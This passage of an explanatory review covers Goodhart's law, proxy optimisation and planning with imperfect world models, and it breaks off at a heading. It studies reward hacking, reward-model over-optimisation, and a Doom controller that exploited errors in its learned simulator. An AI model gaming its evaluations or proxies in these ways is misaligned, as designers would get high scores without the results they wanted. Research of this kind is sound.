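Very large errors are much rarer under a normal distribution than under a power law. A normally distributed error is about 40 million billion times less likely to exceed 10 standard deviations than to exceed 5. Under a power law in which the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, doubling x makes that chance only 8 times smaller.

Kwa and colleagues prove one theorem for each situation. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

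- **Selection keeps helping.** If V has no upper limit, and the ratio P(X > x + 1) / P(X > x) tends to zero as x grows, then the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. Normal errors satisfy this condition.
- **Selection ends up useless.** Suppose that X is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors have a huge sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Suppose also that the tail of V is lighter than that of X, in the sense that x^p × P(V > x) / P(X > x) tends to zero for some p greater than 1. Then the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options, so the agent might as well have chosen at random.

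If the tail of the errors falls as 1/x³, selection ends up useless when the tail of true value falls as 1/x⁵, but the theorem does not apply when it falls as 1/x⁴.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look instead at the correlation between estimate and true value among the top-scoring options. They also assume independence in all but one of their results. When both V and X are normal, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and X is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold, and the average true value levels off, at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1.

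With the same V but power-law errors, the correlation turns negative, so among the top options, those with higher estimates are worse. A worse option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot the size needed by an amount proportional to it. Suppose the density of errors falls as 1/x⁴ and the threshold is 10. Options worth 1 that pass have an average estimate of 14.5, while options worth 0 that pass have an average estimate of 15. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass first climbs, then drops sharply back to what random choice would give.

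When the true value V and the error X both follow power laws, with densities that fall as 1/x^γ and 1/x^β respectively, the correlation rises to 1 if γ is smaller than β. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that it turns negative whenever γ is larger, but a constant in their formula changes sign at γ − β = 1, so the correlation turns negative only if γ exceeds β by more than 1. Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires the same gap.

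These results give very different limits on how selective an agent can safely be. Suppose its estimates have an overall correlation of 0.99 with the true values. If errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If errors are normally distributed, their formula allows the agent to select about one option in 50 billion before the link between estimates and true values weakens much. A high correlation in ordinary conditions is therefore a poor guide to how hard an agent can optimise.

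If errors are independent of an option's true value, even extreme selection cannot do worse on average than random choice. A better option needs less luck to pass any threshold, so the options that pass are on average at least as good as the rest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

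| Outcome | Correlation among accepted options | Average true value of accepted options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | stays positive | rises to its maximum | power-law true value, error with a thinner tail |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum | both normal |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of the maximum | true value between 0 and 1, exponential or power-law error |
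| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum | heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst options |

"Strong" has a different meaning in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper, where it only requires the correlation to turn negative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of accepted options is close to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this fraction is one half, the same as in the grower's correction. If true value varies more than error (a > b), the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, so the outcome is benign. If error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −1/4, and selection lowers the average true value even though both tails are light. But in that case the estimate is negatively correlated with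 true value across all options, so an agent with some data on results could notice this before searching very hard.

The strong outcome is harder to foresee in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example. True value has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur mostly where true value is close to 0. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², options that pass a threshold of 100 are worth only about 0.0001 on average. If it falls as 1/x³, they are worth about 0.000001, so at high thresholds the lighter tail leads to a lower average true value here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case, in which true value has no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thicker for worse options. As the threshold rises, the average true value of accepted options falls without limit.

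Some evidence suggests that this kind of dependence matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like a language model's answers. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model, which suggests that its errors were light-tailed. If those errors were also independent of quality, harder optimisation should keep improving the answers. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in experiments that optimising hard against reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

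El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in a simulation how one wrong number in a model can produce such errors. An algorithm recommends content to a user, whose tastes shift towards what the user has already seen. The designers' model of the user is right except that it underestimates this shift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm at random and scored each one with the designers' model and with the true model of the user. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version the designers' model ranked first had a predicted score of 61,099 and a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539.

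## What happens to the things a model leaves out?

The designers in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation got one number wrong, but an agent whose model lacks a feature altogether has no estimate to correct. If the grower's model leaves out the stream where her fertiliser kills the fish, two plans that differ only in what happens to the fish look identical to her. She may care about her income from fish as much as her income from grain, but she chooses as if her goal didn't include the fish income.

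*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives examples from self-driving cars. A car that minimises travel time may drive fast through a puddle and drench people on the pavement, because its model doesn't cover the effect on pedestrians. In Boston, cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move. Avoiding obstacles was a sensible goal, but the cars' model didn't include the fact that a bird will move if a car edges towards it, which developers later added.

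An omitted feature can still affect a choice through something correlated with it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a person who tried to teach a robot to keep away from their body. The robot could not represent distance from the body, but it could represent distance from a laptop, so it learned to avoid the laptop. That would keep it away from the person only while the laptop was close to them.

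*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on what optimisation tends to do to omitted features. Russell considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which can be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

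### Why maximising a proxy pushes omitted features down

An agent can push a variable to an extreme even when its objective ignores that variable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain that lowering an ignored feature frees scarce resources for the features the objective includes.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each one. Every feature has a floor, below which it cannot go. Every feature also uses up resources, so a state is possible only if its total cost stays within a limit. The agent maximises a proxy, a stand-in for the true goal that depends on only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature that the proxy omits is at its floor. The proof takes four steps:

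1. Suppose the agent has settled on such a state, but some omitted feature is still above its floor.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy doesn't depend on it, and the new state costs less.
3. Spend the saving on a small increase in a feature that the proxy includes. The state is still affordable, and its proxy score is higher.
4. The original state therefore didn't have the highest possible score, which contradicts the assumption.

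An agent can harm things its model leaves out without wanting to. Keeping fertiliser out of a stream costs a grower money, and if her model leaves out the stream, she sees no reason to spend it.

Neth illustrates the theorem with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, both floors are 0, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the unit before. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises x alone. If it starts from (3, 3), uses up the spare resources first and then gives up y only as far as it must, it passes through these states:

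| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The agent does well at first, but it pays for the last quarter of a unit of x with two whole units of y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of these features has a score, and true value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. In the best state, each score is 5 and the total is 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no score can be negative, the agent ends with about 7.07 for each of those two and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. They found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features they put in the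 proxy.

### How bad is the floor?

The theorem shows where the omitted features end up, but not that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". To prove harm, they add a compactness condition. For any level of true value u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must include its own boundary and not stretch to infinity. Loosely, an agent that keeps changing the world in any one direction must eventually run out of resources or bring true value below u. Given some further assumptions, the condition holds if the value each feature adds per unit of resources keeps shrinking towards zero.

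Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits something brings true value to u or below, however low u is, if an omitted feature has a low enough floor. With such a floor, the agent can start from the highest-scoring state worth at least u and raise the proxy score further by giving up a little more of the omitted feature. The states with the highest scores overall must therefore be worth less than u. In Neth's example, lowering the floor of y from 0 to −1 reduces the final value from 4.25 to 3.29, and a floor of −10 reduces it to about −5.7. The agent gains almost nothing by giving up that much y, because x can never exceed 4.32.

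Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on the floor, which compactness leaves out. His example satisfies compactness, but if the agent starts from (2, 2) instead of (3, 3), true value rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the agent still drives y to zero.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than −100, then every feasible state is worth at least −100, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the floors are ignored. But an agent can clearly do harm even when value has a lower limit. Neth maps x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. Compactness then fails, even though moving from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still lowers value.

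He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts every omitted feature at its floor, so the agent misses the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. The agent then ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. These two outcomes correspond to two of the claims about failure in the dose example, that a choice can be worse than the best available and that it can be worse than doing nothing.

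Minimal Balance holds from both of Neth's starting points, because the best state has plenty of y. The best state without any y is worth 4.25, which is less than (3, 3), worth 6, but more than (2, 2), so Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). A crude proxy is therefore more dangerous when the starting point is already fairly good.

Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem about floors supplies the rest of the argument. But people can judge whether Actual Balance holds. The grower's neighbour could ask whether she would be worse off than she is now if the stream died, however good her harvest. He only needs to compare states, whereas compactness also depends on the scale used to measure value.

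Both conditions concern an agent that optimises all the way, and neither shows how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small improvements in the proxy raise true value if the proxy includes the features that currently add the most value per unit of resources and the agent wastes nothing. At (2, 3), for instance, resources spent on x add twice as much value as resources spent on y. Even from (2, 2), the agent reaches (4, 2), worth 6, before the value falls back to 4.25, so it would gain more by stopping early if it could tell when.

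### Evaluations that cover only some qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems. They argue that reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting gaps in its evaluation without achieving what its designer wanted, is a predictable result of optimisation and not a bug that engineers can fix. Their first four axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's effort is limited. From these they conclude that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions and that the result falls short of the best possible.

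This shortfall can be small. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between accuracy, which the evaluation measures, and clarity, which it doesn't. The two matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split is best, with a total quality of √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Wang and Huang treat an agent's motivation as a mixture of the evaluation and the designer's true goal. With an equal mixture, the agent gives accuracy twice the weight of clarity. It splits its effort 80 to 20 and achieves a total of about 13.4, which is 5% below the best result but far above the zero it would get with no effort.

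The loss arises because the evaluation gives some qualities no weight, or the wrong weight, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the result. In Wang and Huang's model, true value is itself a single number, and an agent that maximised a score equal to it would divide its effort perfectly. They nevertheless count a single overall score as covering one dimension, and infer that it leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled.

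Under their fifth axiom, each tool an agent has, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, adds at least one dimension of quality. Some fraction of the pairs of tools also add at least one each, since an agent can combine two tools well or badly. If each tool and each pair adds exactly one, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. Developers who can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions with 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 with 100 tools.

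Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. Their axioms imply that coverage falls if spending on checks grows too slowly, but not that the harm keeps growing. In a version of the square-root example with many equally important qualities, the loss peaks at about 6% when the evaluation covers a third of them, then shrinks towards zero as coverage falls further, because the evaluation diverts less of the agent's effort. The loss is much larger if the agent has little concern for the true goal. If 99% of its motivation comes from an evaluation that covers a tenth of the qualities, it loses about two thirds of the achievable value.

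### Do the features have to compete?

Wang and Huang describe their main result as an instance of a result from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the tests.

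In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus depends on how strongly tasks compete for effort. Suppose tests measure basic skills perfectly, nothing measures creative thinking, and a unit of either is worth 1 to the school. Let c be how much harder an extra unit of work on one makes further work on the other, on a scale where it makes further work on the same task harder by 1. As long as teachers do some of both, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is 1 − c. If the tasks don't affect each other, c is 0 and the school should pay the full 1. If c is 0.5, it should pay 0.5. If effort on the two is completely interchangeable, c is 1 and the best bonus is zero. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, c is negative, and the school should pay more than 1 because the bonus encourages both.

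In another of Holmström and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of that unmeasured care, any bonus for punctuality does harm, because the builder then puts all his effort into speed. A fixed wage is best, but this result depends on their assumption that people will willingly do some work without a bonus.

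An employer can also remove the competition by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Holmström (2016) recommended this in his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*. He listed the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico among the scandals that illustrate the problem, and blamed it on incentives that favoured output over safety.

All these results therefore rely on competition for resources or effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every feature uses up resources, Wang and Huang assume a fixed budget of effort, and Holmström and Milgrom's teachers neglect creative thinking only if the bonus draws effort away from it. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion weakens when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

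Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without dividing the world into competing features. They consider it unclear whether disasters like the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are easy to avoid. They study situations in which almost all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing and the present state of the world is worth much more. A robot that moves its joints at random falls over and does little damage, but an extremely capable robot that maximised a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit it, and would probably bring about one of the worthless outcomes. They prove that, under these conditions, a designer would need to supply an impractically large amount of information to make a fixed objective safe for such an agent. Harm can therefore arise without competition for resources, but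 their argument applies only if good outcomes are rare and the agent is capable enough to reach the bad ones.

### When an omission does no harm

The grower can safely leave the fish out of her model if nothing she does to raise her profit from grain affects the fish. For example, if her field drains away from the stream, she can't raise her profit by neglecting them.

A trade-off can also be harmless if what the agent measures is always worth more than what it gives up. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses up as much of the limit as a unit of x and always adds twice as much value. The agent therefore drives x to its minimum, as the theorem predicts, and this also maximises true value. The first example differs because each further unit of x uses up more of the limit than the last.

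A high floor limits the damage even when the trade-off is bad. In the first example, if y cannot fall below 3, an agent that starts from (3, 3) and maximises x ends with a true value of 6.58 instead of 4.25. A legal limit on how much fertiliser reaches the stream would protect the grower's fish in this way, even though her model omits the stream. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the agent holds every omitted feature constant, and the proxy values the remaining features correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. They add that this is hard when nobody has a full list of the omitted features.

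A proxy can also protect an omitted feature by including something correlated with it, but the correlation must still hold when the agent optimises. Neth points out that the proof about floors still works if people care only about x and the agent maximises y as a proxy, because the two have usually gone together. If the agent can lower x to gain more y, it will, and the correlation disappears. A physical link between the features is safer. Suppose that, in the first example, y can never be more than 1 below x. An agent that maximises x alone must then keep y high too, and it ends near (3.74, 2.74). That state is worth 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64.

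## What goes wrong when an agent plans many steps ahead in a wrong model?

An agent can have the right goal and a model that includes everything it cares about, and still make wrong predictions. If it plans many steps ahead, it predicts each step from the predicted result of the step before, so an early error affects every later prediction.

Researchers usually study this with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states of the world and actions the agent can take. Each action brings a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy's value is the total reward it brings on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If every reward is 1, the total is 1/(1 − γ). This is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead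 the agent takes into account. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a field earns a profit of 1 every year while its soil is healthy. The grower's farming method is harmless, but in her model it has a 1% chance each year of ruining the soil for good, after which the field earns nothing. Her prediction for any single year is almost right, but the error in the field's total value depends heavily on how far ahead she counts:

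| Effective horizon (years) | True value | Value in her model | Error | Largest possible error according to the 2002 lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.99 | 909.01 | 9,990 |

The last column comes from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. Let the model error δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, the error in any policy's value is at most γδ/(1 − γ)². This bound grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, because a longer plan gives the model more chances to go wrong and each error can affect more of the later reward.

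At a horizon of 1,000, the lemma's limit is almost ten times what any policy could earn, so it is useless there. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof counts some errors twice. It allows the model to misplace another δ of the whole probability at every step, although probability that is already in the wrong place cannot go wrong again. With δ at 5%, this reasoning puts 150% of the probability in the wrong place after 30 steps. The true share is at most 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Lobel and Parr replace the old limit with

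1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The grower's field reaches this limit exactly, so nobody can prove a lower one from δ and γ alone.

If an agent adopts the policy that scores highest in its model, it loses at most twice this limit compared with the truly best policy. The model's estimate can be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by at most the limit, and the chosen policy's estimate is at least as high.

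Errors add up this badly only when the damage is permanent. If ruined soil recovered after a year, the same false 1% risk would lower the field's value in the model from 100 to about 99 instead of 50. A small δ is therefore much more reassuring when the agent can recover from bad luck.

### Almost every wrong model misranks some policies

A model can get values wrong and still rank policies correctly, as the grower's straight line did for doses up to 2. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this is very rare when the agent has a rich enough set of policies. Every model is then exploitable, meaning that it ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true environment does or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality.

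"Rich enough" means that the set contains some policy that chooses its actions partly at random, along with every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from that one's. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent choosing from a short list of policies.

We can see why by treating each policy as a point on the ground and its value as the height of the land there. The true environment and the model then give two landscapes over the same ground. If the steepest way up differs between them at some point, a small step in some direction goes up in one landscape and down in the other, so the policies before and after that step are in opposite orders. The model can avoid this only if the steepest way up is the same in both landscapes at every point, in which case they also have the same contour lines and rank all policies alike. If the two landscapes match in even one small region,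 they match everywhere, because in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed amount of the best, however small, and for policies that hardly ever act at random.

However, the reversal may be tiny. Suppose an agent sows one field with probability p and another with probability q. The true value is p + q, but the model slightly overrates the second field, so its value is p + 1.01q. Sowing with probabilities 0.6005 and 0.4 is better than sowing with 0.5 and 0.5 by 0.0005 in reality, but worse by 0.0005 in the model. The model is therefore exploitable, but an agent that optimises fully with it loses nothing, because the best policy in both the model and reality is to sow both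 fields every time.

The paper doesn't settle when an imperfect model is safe for a finite list of policies. It gives an example with three policies where no unexploitable model can rank them differently from the truth. This example is harmless because one policy earns the full reward in every state, another earns nothing, and the third falls in between, so every possible model ranks them correctly.

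### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a stricter kind. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy is really better than another by more than ε, while the model ranks the other higher by more than ε. The paper uses Lobel and Parr's limit to prove that this cannot happen if the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

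With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. To see why, suppose the grower can choose between a harmless method and one that has a 1% chance of ruining the soil each year. With an effective horizon of 11 years, the harmless method is worth 11 and the risky one is worth 10. Her model mixes up the two, so she chooses the risky one and loses exactly 1. With a longer horizon, she would lose more.

If δ falls to 0.0001, H rises to 101 steps, so a model that is a hundred times better allows a horizon only about nine times as long. The paper's rule of thumb is that any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, which gives limits of 10 and 100 steps in these two cases.

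This looks discouraging partly because ε stays at 1 while the largest possible value grows with the horizon. A reversal of 1 is about 9% of that value at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the agent tolerates a reversal of one eleventh of the largest possible value at every horizon, the better model allows 1,001 steps, 91 times as many as the worse model.

An agent with a horizon within H can still lose more than ε, because the definition doesn't count cases where the model ranks the worse policy only slightly higher. By Lobel and Parr's argument, the loss in those cases is at most 2ε.

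A more serious limitation for learned models is that δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent would never meet. If a model is almost perfect in familiar states but useless in a single unfamiliar one, δ is close to 1 and H is about 1 + ε, or two steps when ε is 1. The model could still be good enough for planning a hundred steps ahead if the plan stays in familiar states.

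### Why a shorter horizon can give better plans

An agent sometimes does better in the long run by planning as if it cared only about the near future. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as a way to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in a small data set for real patterns.

Suppose the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where each action leads. If it plans with γ = 0, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward whatever its model predicts, so only one policy can come out best (barring ties). As the planning horizon grows, more policies could come out best under some model, which gives errors in the data more ways to make a bad policy look best. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies that choose a fixed action in each state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, except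 in degenerate cases, at least 256 of them can come out best if the horizon is long enough.

They also prove an upper limit on the total loss, which is the sum of two parts. Suppose rewards are at most 1, the agent's true effective horizon is 100, and it plans with a horizon of h. Ignoring later rewards loses at most 100 − h. The loss from model errors is at most an amount that grows at least as fast as h² and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. The horizon that gives the lowest limit is therefore longer when the agent has more data. But the limit is too loose to help an agent choose h. No policy can lose more than 100, yet with 10 states, 2 actions and ten observations of each action in each state, the limit at 95% confidence is above 100 for every h.

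Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each MDP, they created data sets of 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with various discount factors, and measured how well each plan did in the true MDP. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65. That corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the true discount factor.

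Horizons this short probably suit random MDPs better than most real problems. In a random MDP, each action can send the agent to any of about half the states, so the effects of a choice soon fade and looking far ahead helps little. A grower who might permanently ruin her soil has more to lose from a three-year horizon. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study the loss from short horizons when the model is accurate, and identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit it.

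Too little computation can have the same effect as too little data. In another of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, an agent had an accurate simulator for the game RockSample but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. It scored highest when it looked a moderate number of steps ahead. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

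An agent can choose a horizon without knowing its model error by planning at different horizons with part of its data and testing the plans on the rest. When Jiang and colleagues tried this on 10,000 random MDPs, the results were close to those of the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. The horizon can also vary by state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how much error builds up around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where the model is worse. It learned good policies more efficiently with this method than with the alternatives tested.

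*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) finds support for shorter planning horizons, especially when the agent cannot observe the full state of the world, as is usually the case for bounded agents.

### The agent that cheated its own simulator

The best-known experiment on exploitation is in *World Models* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

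Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a neural network that predicts what the player will see next and whether the player will die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned simulation and tested it in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Sometimes its movements made a fireball vanish as it formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which made them easier to find.

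The simulator draws each prediction at random from a range of possibilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how varied the draws are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and averaged their real scores over 100 games (± shows the spread):

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
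| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the end in the simulation, but in the real game they scored slightly worse than random play, a difference small enough to be chance. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulation and beat the top public leaderboard score of 820.

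At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any policy therefore got a nearly perfect score, and the controller gained almost nothing by learning to dodge. Fireballs were missing from the model, much as the stream was missing from the grower's. People often cite this result as a case of exploitation, but the vanishing fireballs in the early experiments are a better example, because there the controller's own movements caused the false prediction.

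Raising the temperature made fireballs move more erratically than in the real game, but it also made tricks harder to find. A less realistic simulation was therefore the most useful. But Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to find this out, so an agent with only the simulator could not have picked the best temperature this way.

### Does a better planner do more harm?

If exploitation is the main danger, an agent that searches harder with the same model should get worse results in reality. Several tests of this published in November 2026 had mixed results.

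In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a maze. Its planner starts with random actions and adjusts them step by step to bring the predicted outcome closer to a target. Liu and colleagues stopped the search at different points, carried out the plans and measured how far from the target the robot ended up. This error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 search steps, then levelled off, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between predicted and actual error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

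They also gave the model eight plans at a time and checked whether it could pick the best one. A random pick would succeed 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | How often the model picked the best | Actual error of its pick | Average gap between actual and predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long searches with the model | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements from similar situations | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
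| A separate network trained to suggest plans for the target | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model was somewhat useful for comparing ordinary plans, but no better than chance at comparing plans it had helped to optimise. This may be partly because eight optimised plans are more alike, and so harder to tell apart. The long searches led to better results than the recorded movements, which did not aim at the target, so most of the extra search was wasted rather than harmful. Results were better still when the model only chose among 100 plans from the separate network, which gave an actual error of 20.2.

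Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, found that better search can greatly reduce failures. They tested three published world models on three tasks each to measure how many failures were due to the planner. The models had learned from blocks of five actions, and the actions within a block were usually similar. The standard planner chose each of the five independently at random, so they tended to cancel out and seldom produced a strong movement in one direction. When Yin and colleagues made the planner choose one action per block and repeat it, failures fell from 135 to 61 out of 1,188 attempts, with the same models and the same number of simulated plans. Better planning could therefore have prevented at least 55% of the original failures without a better model (or at least 38%, allowing for chance at the 95% level).

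The same change backfired in one case. The standard planner carries out an average of its best plans, but another planner carries out the single plan with the best predicted score. On a block-pushing task, repeating actions lowered this second planner's successes from 52 to 34 out of 96. Yin and colleagues examined 24 of these attempts and found that 35% of the planned movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with under 1% for the averaging planner. The typical outcome scored four times as badly as the model had predicted. On the two navigation tasks, however, repeating actions helped even the single-plan planner.

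*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested directly for exploitation of a model's errors and found no sign that a stronger planner did it more. A simulated robot had to reach goals without touching hazards, using a model learned from recorded data. Two planners sampled many random plans and narrowed the search towards the best ones. A third took a sampled plan and improved it by following the model's gradients, which should make the model's errors easier to exploit. For all three, predicted reward exceeded actual reward by about 2, and the differences between planners were small enough to be chance.

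This is weaker evidence against exploitation than it may seem. The sampling planners were already optimising hard, since at the shortest horizon they tried 65,536 plans in each of six rounds before every move. Younger also trained the model's estimates of later rewards to favour the better actions in the data, which caused some of the shared optimism. The optimism rose from about 2.1 at a horizon of 10 steps to about 2.5 at 30, as one would expect if errors compound. But Younger trained a separate model for each horizon, so differences between the models may explain the rise.

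These tests suggest that the strength of the search matters less than whether it leads to actions that are rare in the model's training data. Such actions are hard to avoid if the agent is to do better than the behaviour in that data. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for self-driving cars whose models learn from recordings of competent drivers. A planner that considers only manoeuvres like those in the recordings can rely on its model's predictions, but can hardly drive better than the people it learned from. If it also considers braking later or pulling out sooner, it may find a better manoeuvre, but it tends to choose the ones its model overrates most.

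## Is a wrong model the same problem as a wrong goal?

An agent can also predict well and still choose badly because it pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the grower hires a worker to spread her fertiliser and pays him 10 per field plus 3 for every unit he applies. He knows the true profit curve exactly. If the spreader holds 10 units, he applies all 10, earns 40 and leaves her with a loss of 50 before she has paid him. She would have chosen the same dose herself, because his pay, 10 + 3x, is the same function as her straight-line estimate of profit. Better measurements could change her choice but not his, because he already knows the curve and is paid by the unit.

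### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

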